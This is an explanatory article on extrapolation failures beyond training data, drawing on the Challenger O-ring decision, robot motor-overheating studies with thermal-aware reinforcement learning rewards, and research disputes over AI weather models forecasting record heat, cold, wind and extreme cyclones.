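The method also had trouble with hysteretic transitions, in which a system jumps to a distant state and does not jump back as soon as the parameter returns below the threshold. The model missed such a transition entirely without disturbances, and with them it predicted that the old state would become unstable, but its later predictions diverged to absurd values. Patel and Ott suspect that pre-transition data alone will usually be enough only when the transition is not hysteretic. A hybrid model did much better, with fewer than 1% of its runs failing to make the transition, even though two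 constants in its physical equations were twice their true values.

The regular and chaotic motions of the Lorenz system come from the same equations, so observing one can reveal something about the other. But the invented machine's trip is a separate mechanism that has no effect below 100 °C. Drift or disturbances within the logs could improve the temperature forecast, but they could not reveal the trip's setting.

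### Why records stop short of the limit

Operators and protective systems keep machines within a safe band. The space shuttle's main engines ran at 65 to 104% of a specified thrust, and an automatic controller shut an engine down if its turbine temperature passed a "redline". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reports that a burned-through tank cut off the engines' fuel during Challenger's last flight in 1986. Once the fuel pump pressure fell below 140 pounds per square inch, the control program rejected the readings as beyond reasonable limits. The turbines overheated and the controllers began shutting the engines down, though the engines had not caused the accident. Protective systems like these can leave fewer readings near a limit, both by discarding unusual readings and by ending the run. Longer logs from normal operation will mostly add readings from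 the same safe band.

Failures can also be too harmful to collect. In a tokamak, a fusion device that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field, a disruption is a sudden loss of confinement that can damage the machine. A model for predicting disruptions needs examples of them, but operators want as few as possible. The shuttle programme had the same difficulty, because before Challenger its flights had damaged seals but never lost a shuttle. Tests of parts can fill some of this gap. In 1985, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket motors, ran small-scale pressure tests on the seals.

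Sometimes the records leave out the variable that decides the outcome. Widmer and Kubat describe a load-sharing program that had no information about the kind of jobs running. In a medical case reported in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, the missing variable was how a hospital stains its tissue samples. A network trained on images from three hospitals ranked a tumour image above a normal one about 99.8% of the time at those hospitals, but only 75% of the time at another. Converting every image to the same stain colours raised the 75% to 98%. More images from the original hospitals would have contained the same few staining styles. The conversion was possible because staining affects the colours of the image. A clogged filter does not affect the speed setting, so the setting cannot be used to correct for it.

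A record may end before a slow effect appears. Lithium-ion batteries often lose capacity gradually over hundreds of charging cycles and then reach a "knee", after which they lose it much faster. A record that ends before the knee contains only the gradual decline. For the invented machine, suppose the owner never changes the filter, and clogging raises the heat build-up by 1% of its original value each week. After 12 weeks, output at speed 60 is still exactly 120 units an hour, but the steady temperature has risen from 68.2 to 73.4 °C. At that rate it will reach 100 °C after about 74 weeks. A longer record would help in this case, and so would logging the temperature from the start.

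Developers often use simulations to produce data that would be expensive or dangerous to collect, but a simulation can omit the limit too. *The Machine Learning Approach to Moment Closure Relations for Plasma* (Burles and Camporeale, 2025) reviews an example from plasma physics. Kinetic simulations track the distribution of particles over position and velocity, which takes six dimensions plus time and often requires too much computation at large scales. Fluid simulations track only averages such as density and pressure. The equation for each average depends on the next one in the series, so physicists must cut the series off with an assumption.

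Some of these assumptions leave out a physical limit on the plasma. Pressure along the magnetic field can differ from pressure across it, but as the difference grows, small instabilities scatter the particles and reduce the difference. The simplest fluid models, called adiabatic, cannot reproduce this feedback. A learned model trained only on their results would have no example of it, however many simulations its developers ran. Robot simulators that ignore motor heat leave a similar gap in the training data.

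The remaining cause is that the knowledge exists but nobody has put it in the data. The invented machine's trip setting is one example, since an engineer or a manual could supply it. People can also fail to use such knowledge when they have it, as happened before the Challenger launch.

### Challenger and the cold O-rings

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing everyone on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right booster rocket. Rubber O-rings were meant to seal such joints, and each booster had three primary rings.

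The forecast for launch time was 31 °F (about −1 °C), while the coldest earlier launch had been at 53 °F (about 12 °C). Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol engineer, later told the Presidential Commission that he and his colleagues had objected because they were "way below our data base". Thiokol initially advised against launching below 53 °F, the lowest launch temperature it had experience with, although nobody had shown that the rings would fail just below it.

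In *Challenger*, Cherry reprints the introduction to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley on the decision to launch. They describe a three-hour teleconference the night before the launch, in which a plot of earlier O-ring damage against temperature played an important part. The plot included only the seven flights with damage, because people thought the other flights gave no information about the effect of temperature. The two flights with the largest numbers of damaged rings were the coldest of the seven, at 53 °F, and the warmest, at 75 °F, so temperature seemed to make no difference.

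Simonoff (1999) gives a different account of the evening in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*. He writes that two Thiokol employees offered this comparison only afterwards, to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts faxed that night were even less informative. The mistake is the same in both accounts. Simonoff lists all 23 earlier flights whose rings engineers could examine, and the table groups these flights by temperature.

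| Launch temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63 °F | 4 | 4 | 5 of 24 |
| 66–69 °F | 6 | 0 | 0 of 36 |
| 70–75 °F | 8 | 3 | 4 of 48 |
| 76–81 °F | 5 | 0 | 0 of 30 |

All four flights below 65 °F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. Simonoff fitted a logistic curve, which gives the probability *p* that a ring is damaged at temperature T in °F:

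ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 T.

This gives 0.26 at 53 °F and 0.82 at 31 °F. Simonoff also fitted the curve without the damaged 75 °F flight, where hot gas had passed two rings but had not eroded them as it had on the other flights. This raised the estimate for 31 °F to 0.96.

The flight data gave good reason to worry about the cold, but they were not enough to determine what would happen at 31 °F. Simonoff's conclusion that, with hindsight, the disaster was "not at all surprising" given the data available is too strong if it rests on the flight record alone. The launch was 22 degrees colder than the coldest earlier flight, and the earlier flights spanned only 28 degrees. Even assuming that the logistic curve still holds at 31 °F, the statistics printed with the fit to all 23 flights imply a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.99 for the probability of ring damage there. Ring damage also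 did not necessarily mean losing the shuttle, since every earlier flight with damaged rings had returned.

The engineers had other evidence. A chart in the Presidential Commission's hearing records lists an O-ring's hardness as 70 at 70 °F and up to 85 at 20 °F, on the durometer scale for rubber. Thiokol's fax to NASA that night stated that colder rings would be harder and that harder rings would take longer to seat. Roger Boisjoly, another Thiokol engineer, testified about bench tests in which a ring kept contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds but could not maintain it as the joint opened under pressure. That initial contact had reassured him about flying under normal conditions, meaning those within the existing data. A ring that seated more slowly in the cold would undermine that reassurance.

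This evidence gave a physical reason to expect worse sealing in the cold, which the flight record alone could not, but it did not give an exact temperature at which the joint would fail. Thiokol's management reversed the company's advice. Its fax recommending launch described the harder rings but also called the temperature data "not conclusive."

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident, and quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." The Presidential Commission found that NASA also did not accept its own engineers' earlier judgment that the joint design was unacceptable.

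The officials who made the final decision did not know of Thiokol's original advice or that its engineers still opposed the launch. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, testified that he had chosen not to take the warning to the next level of management. The Presidential Commission considered it highly unlikely that the officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

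## How did walking robots come to overheat, and what fixed it?

Legged robots are real counterparts of the invented machine. Their joint motors often overheat before the battery runs out. When a motor reaches a set temperature, built-in software stops it, and the robot may fall. Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* that their Unitree G1 robot at first fell after running about 50 metres because this protection had stopped its motors.

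A locomotion policy controls many of these robots. It is a neural network that turns sensor readings and a commanded speed into joint movements, typically 50 times a second. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the policy controls thousands of simulated robots and a program adjusts it to earn more reward for things like keeping to the commanded speed and staying upright. The simulators generally calculate positions, speeds and forces but not motor temperatures. A simulated motor can therefore keep up a torque (turning force) that would shut down a real one in minutes, and nothing in the training discourages this.

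Simulators are starting to include heat. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), the widely used robot simulator added a motor model with an optional temperature effect in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* explains that heat raises the simulated motor's electrical resistance. The model leaves out the way real drives cut the current near a maximum temperature, so the simulated motor lacks this protection unless the user adds it.

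### Why the hottest motor matters

A motor's torque is proportional to its current, and the heat produced in its windings, called Joule heating, is proportional to the square of the current. The heat therefore grows with the square of the torque τ:

P = *k* τ².

*From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) measured *k* for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, at 0.494 watts per squared newton-metre. At 25 °C, a hip or thigh motor produces about 12 watts of heat when holding 5 newton-metres and about 49 when holding 10. Splitting a load equally between two motors halves the total heat, so each produces a quarter of what one motor would alone.

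The robot stops when any one motor reaches its limit, however cool the others are. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the Go2-W, which has wheels instead of feet. Under the manufacturer's controller, at 1 m/s in 28 °C air, its hottest motor reached 84 °C and the robot shut down after 34 minutes. Under the team's own policy, the hottest motor levelled off at around 60 °C and the robot was still going at 51 minutes, even though its motors were working harder overall, as measured by average squared torque per motor.

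| Joint | Manufacturer's controller (N²m²) | Team's policy (N²m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | 20.5 | 7.8 |
| Thigh | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Calf | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Wheel | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Total | 40.3 | 46.3 |

The legs gradually splay as the wheels roll, and the hip motors strain to hold them. These motors are inside the body, where they probably cool poorly. The team's policy occasionally lifts the feet so the legs can return to their original position. The thigh motors then carry nearly as much load as the hip motors had, but they don't overheat, so a torque that is safe in one joint may be too much in another.

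The manufacturer does not publish how its controller works, so the controller's failure may not have come from learning in simulation. But Matsuzawa and colleagues had also trained a policy for rough terrain in a simulator that did not model heat, and that policy concentrated the load in the same way.

### Short episodes and slow heating

Adding temperature to the simulator is not enough, because reinforcement learning episodes often last only 20 to 40 seconds, while a leg motor takes tens of minutes to warm up. If the invented machine went from speed 60 to speed 90 for 20 seconds, its temperature would rise only from 68.2 to 68.8 °C. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts of heat in a Go2 motor adds about half a degree in 20 seconds, although the motor would eventually settle about 20 degrees higher. A reward based on the current temperature is therefore nearly the same for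 a gait that will overheat the robot as for one that won't.

Their solution was to base the reward on the temperature each motor would settle at if the robot kept walking the same way. The steady-state formula gives this temperature for the invented machine without a long run. A robot with twelve motors that warm one another needs a larger model.

### Thirteen temperatures and 22 parameters

The team used a thermal network, which treats each part of the robot as a lump with a single temperature. Heat flows between lumps in proportion to their temperature difference. There are 13 lumps, or nodes, one for each motor and one for the body. Each motor's temperature T*ⱼ* follows

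C dT*ⱼ*/d*t* = Q*ⱼ* − *gⱼ*(T*ⱼ* − T_air) − Σ *gⱼₖ*(T*ⱼ* − T*ₖ*),

where C is the heat needed to warm the motor by one degree, Q*ⱼ* is the heat it produces, and each *g* measures how easily heat flows along one path. The sum covers the neighbouring motors and the body. Q*ⱼ* includes Joule heating, friction and the standby power of the electronics, and cooling by the air improves as the robot walks faster.

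Ségas and colleagues fitted the model's 22 parameters to two recordings of one robot, each over four hours long, with varied speeds and loads. Temperatures alone could not determine all 22, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and *g* would leave the predicted temperatures unchanged. So the team first used the measured battery power to set three electrical parameters, then fitted the other 19 to the temperatures. Without the first step, the fitted idle power was 18 watts instead of the measured 44, and the model's predictions for other runs were worse.

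The team used nine further runs to choose among 1,129 versions of the network, then tested the chosen version once on twelve more. Its typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.88 °C on the nine and 0.97 °C on the twelve. These 21 runs included a second robot, learned gaits and payloads of up to 10 kg, and ten ended in a thermal shutdown.

To find the steady-state temperatures, the team averaged the squared torques and joint speeds over the gait and set every rate of change to zero. This leaves 13 linear equations:

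A T_ss = b, so T_ss = A⁻¹b.

T_ss is the list of steady-state temperatures, A mainly describes how heat flows between the nodes and to the air, and b contains the heat sources and the air temperature. The heat capacities don't appear because they affect only how long the warming takes. A computer can solve the equations in microseconds, so the training program solved them at every step for every simulated robot, using averages over roughly the last second. A change of gait therefore changed the reward almost immediately.

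The reward rescales each predicted temperature so that 40 °C or less counts as 0 and 80 °C as 1. It then combines the twelve rescaled values *xⱼ* into a penalty:

penalty = ((*x*₁²⁰ + … + *x*₁₂²⁰) / 12)^(1/20).

Because of the high power, the penalty depends mostly on the hottest motors. If one motor would settle at 80 °C and the other eleven at 40 °C, the penalty is 0.88, but if all twelve would settle at 60 °C, it is 0.5. An ordinary average would give 0.08 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it would favour the robot with one very hot motor. The policy receives no temperature reading, during training or afterwards.

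### From 19 minutes to 174

Ségas and colleagues compared the new policy with a baseline trained without the thermal model. The baseline's rewards already discouraged uneven use of power. Each robot carried 5 kg at a commanded 1 m/s on a flat indoor floor. The robot using the baseline shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. The robot using the new policy walked for 174 minutes and 10.0 km, until its battery was empty, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature of about 86 °C. It also drew less power, 142 watts compared with 244 for the baseline.

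The second test used a factory circuit with a steep staircase and a ramp, and no payload. The baseline overheated after 25 laps (6.2 km), while the new policy completed 47 laps (11.2 km) on one battery and stayed 22 °C below the limit. The baseline ran in the cooler room in both tests (22 °C against 26 °C on the flat floor and 23 °C against 25 °C on the circuit), which put the new policy at a disadvantage. The study is a preprint, and these endurance results come from one run of each policy in each test.

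Comparison with a stronger baseline shows more clearly how much the thermal model itself contributed. The team trained this baseline with an extra penalty on squared torque, set as high as possible while still letting the policy learn every terrain. In simulation with 5 kg and 30 °C air, the hottest motor would settle at about 131 °C under the ordinary baseline, 80 °C under the stronger one and 72 °C under the new policy. The torque penalty thus achieved 51 of the 59 degrees of improvement. The stronger baseline might also have avoided a shutdown on the real robot, but the team did not report an endurance run with it. The increase from 19 to 174 minutes is therefore good evidence that training should account for heat, but not that doing so requires a 22-parameter model.

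The new policy was only slightly less agile. On simulated stairs, its speed error was 18 to 19% larger than the ordinary baseline's, a difference of about 0.02 to 0.03 m/s at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. The stronger baseline's error was larger by a similar amount. On the uphill slope, the new policy finished closer to its target than the ordinary baseline did, and all the policies almost always stayed upright.

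### Policies that read the temperature

Two earlier studies in 2026 gave the policy the motor temperatures directly. Their approach goes back to *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), which describes a walking robot version of Disney's snowman. The robot's neck motor, which holds up a heavy head inside a costume, reached 100 °C in 40 seconds under an ordinary policy. When the policy received temperature as an input and was trained with a thermal reward, the motor averaged 77.3 °C at the end of an hour, below its 80 °C limit. The fitted thermal model implies a time constant of about 26 seconds, so the neck motor heats much faster than a walking robot's leg motors, and its heating is easier to learn in short training episodes.

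In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (March 2026), Qian, Wan and colleagues adapted this reward to the legs of a Unitree A1. The reward falls when a motor warms faster than an allowed rate, which shrinks to zero at 60 °C, a condition borrowed from control barrier functions. The rate of warming responds to torque at once, even though the temperature hardly changes during a 20-second episode. To provide enough examples of overheating, the team started many episodes with the motors near or above 60 °C.

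On flat ground with a 3 kg load, the A1 walked for about 7 minutes under the baseline policy before a knee motor overheated and it stopped. Under the new policy, it walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery was empty. The runs were outdoors, and their starting temperatures differed. The new policy made the robot walk cautiously even when the motors were cool, which Qian and colleagues say hindered it on steep slopes and stairs. But they had trained the policy on nearly flat ground, which may also have contributed.

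Ségas and colleagues object that the rate of warming depends on the starting temperature as well as the gait. A cold motor warms quickly under a gait that would barely warm one already near its steady-state temperature. Their own reward avoids this problem, but their policy has no temperature input, so it can't make the robot walk more vigorously when the motors are cool and more gently when they are hot.

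In May 2026, Wan, Lin and colleagues tried to provide that flexibility in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*. They trained an ordinary policy on varied terrain and froze it, then trained a second network, called a residual policy, that takes motor temperatures as input and adds corrections to the first policy's joint targets. Training penalizes large corrections and further warming of hot motors, so the second network should intervene little while the robot is cool.

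The team tested this on a 650 m outdoor route with slopes, cobblestones and stairs, again using an A1 carrying 3 kg. The ordinary policy overheated after about 5 minutes, before the halfway point. The combined policy finished in about 13 minutes without any motor reaching 50 °C, so this run did not test how that policy behaves near the 60 °C limit.

In simulations with motors starting at 58 °C, the ordinary policy overheated in about 70% of trials and the combined policy in fewer than 10%. But the combined policy drifted off its path in about 70% of the stair trials and 45% of the slope trials, because it turned aside when the motors were heating quickly. When its motors were cool, it crossed the same terrain about as well as the ordinary policy. It largely corrected the excessive caution, but near the temperature limit it often avoided overheating by leaving the path it was told to follow.

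A single network trained with the same thermal reward fell on the outdoor stairs. That comparison is somewhat biased towards the residual design, because Wan and colleagues had trained the single network with this reward on nearly flat ground. They chose flat ground because the same training on rough terrain had left the robot standing still.

### Who found the limit?

In all of these projects, people learned about the heat problem from real robots or earlier reports of them, then measured the motors or borrowed someone else's measurements, and chose a temperature limit. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026), which trains a climbing robot, took the settings for its motor-heat model from real failures. The policies did find useful ways to keep the motors cool. Those trained by Qian and colleagues and by Ségas and colleagues learned to walk with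 a higher body, which reduces the torque needed to support it. But the policies did not discover that hot motors shut down, and they would have adapted just as readily to a wrong limit.

Some remedies didn't involve learning. Inami and colleagues penalised torque in their running robot's hottest joint during training, but they also attached metal plates to carry heat away and wrote a program that lowered the speed limit once the motor electronics passed 120 °C. The program was set to stop the robot at 127 °C, just below the 130 °C at which they had seen the built-in protection activate. In a 100 m race in August 2026, the program began slowing the robot after 22 seconds, and the temperature peaked at 123 °C. In the 1500 m, at a lower fixed speed limit, it peaked at 119 °C.

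### Does the thermal model have a training range too?

The Go2's thermal model was accurate somewhat beyond the data used to fit it. The fitting runs used one robot, the manufacturer's gait and loads of at most 5 kg, but the model also worked for a second robot, learned gaits and a 10 kg load. This is less surprising than it would be for a purely learned model, because its equations describe how heat flows. But all the recordings were indoors, away from wind and direct sun, and at speeds of 1.4 m/s or less.

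A hot day would be a problem even if the model were perfect. When the robot carried 5 kg in a 26 °C room, the new policy's hottest motor was at about 72 °C. In this model, each extra degree of air temperature raises the motor's steady-state temperature by at least one degree, so at 40 °C the motor would reach the 86 °C threshold. In direct sun, it could reach the threshold at a lower air temperature.

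The simulator can also be wrong about the torques that go into the thermal model. When Ségas and colleagues put torques and joint speeds from the real 5 kg run into the model, the predicted steady-state temperature was 4.6 °C higher than in simulation. Without a payload, the gap was 0.8 °C. Nobody can check the baseline's predicted 131 °C on a working Go2, because the robot shuts down at about 86 °C.

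Sudden heavy loads may need a different equation. *RAIPAL* (2026), a study of a humanoid arm, found that a thermal network describes motor heating well at moderate loads, but at high loads the windings heat faster than the surrounding metal can carry the heat away. A model with one temperature per motor could miss a dangerously hot winding. The steady-state equation also applies only while the robot keeps walking in the same way. During one outdoor run by Matsuzawa and colleagues, the Go2-W's wheels became entangled with another robot's, and its motors heated sharply as they pushed until it came free.

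## Do weather and flood models fail beyond the historical record?

Weather and river forecasting allow much larger tests of extrapolation than walking robots do, because instruments usually keep measuring when conditions break a record. But a record is only the most extreme value so far, not a physical limit, and the atmosphere obeys the same equations beyond it. A learned model could therefore predict accurately beyond a record, just as the rule "output = 2*s*" does between speeds 60 and 79. Researchers disagree about whether current models do.

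### Heat, cold and wind records

The main evidence that they don't comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared three AI weather models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models had learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

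Zhang and colleagues used a quarter-degree grid and kept the 244,450 land cells outside Antarctica. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. A reading in the test year counted as a record if it broke one of these extremes. For 2020, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

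The heat total is only about one in 1,100 readings. It also overstates the number of separate events, because one heatwave covers many neighbouring cells and can last for days. A mild January day can count too, if no earlier January reading in that cell was as warm.

HRES forecast record heat, cold and wind more accurately than the AI models did, and its lead was largest in the first few days. The AI models also forecast fewer records than occurred. Two days ahead, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a reading broke the old record, because they increasingly underestimated the heat, cold or wind. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold, and it only slightly underestimated heat and wind.

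Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. They argue that HRES has no such cap because it solves physical equations. Several replies in June and October 2026 dispute this interpretation.

### Forecasting the average

The replies begin with how the AI models are trained, which is usually by minimising squared error or something similar. If Y is an uncertain quantity and *a* is the forecast, the expected squared error is

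E[(Y − *a*)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − *a*)²,

which is smallest when *a* equals the average, E[Y]. Suppose the invented machine's filter were clogged on one day in ten, and its logs included the resulting trips. A model that knew only the speed would predict a sustained output of 108 units an hour at speed 60, although the machine can sustain only 120 or nothing.

Weather forecasts have a similar problem. Small errors in the starting measurements grow, so several outcomes may be possible a few days ahead. The average of these outcomes is milder than the most extreme one, so a model that forecasts the average will forecast too few records, even when it has learned the chance of a record as well as the data allow.

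Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that this can also produce errors that grow with the record margin. A simple case shows how. Let Y be the difference between the day's temperature and the normal temperature, and let M be the ideal average forecast of it. Assume that both follow a joint normal distribution and that the forecast captures a share R² of the variation in Y. On days when Y turns out to be *y*, the forecast is too low by an average of

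*y* − E[M | Y = *y*] = (1 − R²) *y*.

If the forecast captures 90% of the variation, it will be on average 1 degree too low on days 10 degrees above normal and 1.5 degrees too low on days 15 degrees above. The error grows in proportion to the departure from normal, even though no forecast of the average outcome could do better. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found therefore do not by themselves show that the models have a cap.

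HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it shows one possible course of the weather and is not pulled towards the average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason for its smaller errors on records in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. However, averaging does not fully explain why HRES did better.

On days when Y turned out to be *y*, a single run of a perfect physical model with the same information as the ideal average forecast would be too low by the same amount on average. This is because the run's random variation is unrelated to what the real weather did. That variation would also add to its squared error, so the ideal average forecast would beat the ideal single run even on record days.

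So HRES's lead needs another explanation. HRES may forecast extremes too often or make better use of the available information, or the data used for scoring may favour it. The AI models may also fall short of the ideal average forecast. Fresher starting data does not explain the lead. Zhang and colleagues note that the ERA5 data used to start the AI forecasts included observations from up to nine hours after the starting time, compared with three hours for HRES.

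HRES did differ from a typical run. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts for the same time, each with slightly different starting conditions. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES forecast a higher temperature than the ensemble's average on more than 80% of heat records. A typical member of a well-calibrated ensemble would do so about half the time.

### Misses and false alarms

Zhang and colleagues' main score covers only cases in which a record occurred, so it leaves out false alarms. A forecaster would do well on it by predicting each day what the temperature would be if a record were broken, however unlikely that is. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

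Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem and ran other tests. In one, they looked only at cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record. In another, they raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by varying amounts and counted both misses and false alarms. HRES performed better in both.

Zhongwei Zhang, the lead author of that study, also co-wrote one of the October replies. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer model, Aurora, on records set in 2022, scoring all four against the same data. The table converts the paper's heat results into numbers per 1,000 records that occurred, combining forecasts made one to ten days ahead.

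| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES correctly forecast about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raised nearly nine times as many false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record was set, HRES generally came first, as it had in the original study. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, HRES came last for longer forecasts and Aurora was generally best.

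The second score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that it arguably favours models trained on squared error. People issuing heat warnings may care more about avoiding misses, because missing a deadly heatwave can do more harm than a false alarm. For them, the counts in the table are more useful than either ranking.

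HRES forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, and the false alarms help explain its small errors on those records. But it forecast roughly the right number of cold and wind records and still generally had the smallest errors on them. The scoring data came from ECMWF's own system, which may have helped HRES slightly.

Another way to compare the models is by how much information their forecasts contain, even if the values are too mild. For example, a model that is always two degrees too cool is easy to correct. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used the weather that followed each model's forecasts to convert every forecast into probabilities. After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records in 2020 for every variable and forecast length they tested.

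This measures what a forecast could achieve with the best possible correction, because the team fitted the correction to the same year they scored. A real forecaster would have to fit it to earlier years. The correction could then give no probability to a record broken by a larger margin than any already seen at that place, so it is also limited by its training data. When the team fitted it to 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES largely held for moderately extreme weather. The loss of accuracy generally grew at more extreme thresholds.

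The October study found that the models' forecasts were about equally informative about records, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so. The AI models' forecasts were usually too mild, while HRES gave too many false alarms, especially in longer-range forecasts. The similar information content is encouraging for anyone who can correct the forecasts, but someone who uses an AI model's raw output will still miss most records.

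### Ensembles and record heat

Some newer AI models produce an ensemble of possible forecasts instead of one average. The share of forecasts that exceed a record is the predicted probability of breaking it. Comparing one ensemble with another avoids the mismatch between an average and a single run. Wessel and colleagues tested two of these models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), against the ECMWF ensemble on heat over land in 2022.

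Depending on the forecast length, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all of ECMWF's forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, but the AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

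An ensemble could miss fewer records just by spreading its forecasts widely, so Wessel and colleagues also used the Brier score. If a forecast gives a record the probability *p*, its penalty is (1 − *p*)² when the record occurs and *p*² when it doesn't. Exaggerating the probability of a rare event therefore makes the average score worse. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better on records than ECMWF, and WeatherGen scored 21% better.

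Part of this gap arises because members of the ECMWF ensemble tend to be too similar near the ground, a known weakness that weather services often correct statistically. After a standard correction, the ensemble missed 9 to 16% of records, about as few as the AI ensembles. But it then forecast records too often, and its Brier score improved by only 14%.

Van Velthoven and colleagues looked at records broken by larger margins. They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble, using a score that covers both the probability and the size of a record. They expressed each margin in standard deviations, based on how much that month's highest temperature varies from year to year. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than ECMWF's on heat at the old record, and 55 to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it.

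Most of the AI ensembles' gain at the larger margin came from times when no such heat occurred, even though the result looks like the opposite of a cap. The ECMWF ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it happened, so the AI ensembles gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 readings passed the higher threshold, and on those WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18% worse than ECMWF's. The result is good evidence that the AI ensembles forecast rare heat more selectively, but little evidence of how well they predict the most extreme heat when it occurs.

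The results for cold were stronger, because all four AI ensembles beat ECMWF on the extreme readings themselves two days ahead. For wind, three of the four beat ECMWF at every forecast length when the threshold was the old record. At longer forecast lengths, two of those three no longer beat it when the threshold was further beyond the record.

### Which record of the weather?

Researchers also have to choose which estimate of the actual weather to score a forecast against. Instruments don't measure every grid cell, so researchers use either ERA5 or the HRES analysis, which is the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

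In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored HRES against its own analysis and the AI models against ERA5. HRES still performed better when they scored operational AI models against the HRES analysis. When Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid, the temperature result depended on the reference dataset. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records two days ahead when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the HRES analysis was the reference.

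The choice of reference data also affects the results for the AI ensembles. Wessel and colleagues' main results score forecasts against the HRES analysis, which WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen were also trained on. Against ERA5, the two models' lead over the ECMWF ensemble was inconsistent, and the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for record-breaking values at 00:00 UTC.

Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. Both AI ensembles still beat ECMWF's, with Brier scores for records that were 7 to 19% better. But even the AI ensembles' highest forecasts were too low for about half of the station records, compared with 62 to 63% for ECMWF's.

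Much of the dispute over temperature is about scoring. The ranking can change with the treatment of false alarms, the type of forecast and the data used as the truth. The wind results are better evidence of a weakness in the single-forecast AI models themselves. In the 2020 comparison, HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever data Van Velthoven and colleagues used. But this result depends partly on which records are compared, because the AI models did better against ERA5 on wind records that they and HRES had both forecast.

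In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, an author of the original study, called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. That was a reasonable conclusion from the forecasts his team had tested, but the October results make it hard to extend that conclusion to AI ensemble forecasts of record heat. His team is now evaluating probabilistic AI models too, according to Physics World.

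### Removing the strongest storms

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. A temperature of 40 °C is extraordinary in London but common in some deserts. Tests on local records therefore can't show how a model performs when its training data contain nothing comparable from anywhere.

A "gray swan" is an event that is possible but so rare that it is missing from the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated this by removing strong storms from the training data of an AI weather model called FourCastNet. They trained several versions of the model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, another had no tropical cyclones of Category 3, 4 or 5, and others lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic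 or only in the western Pacific. The team then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual test did not reveal the problem. But the version trained without strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Sun told Lerner and Cerf, who wrote about the study for the University of California, that the model predicted that a storm was coming but always forecast it as Category 2, the strongest category left in its training data.

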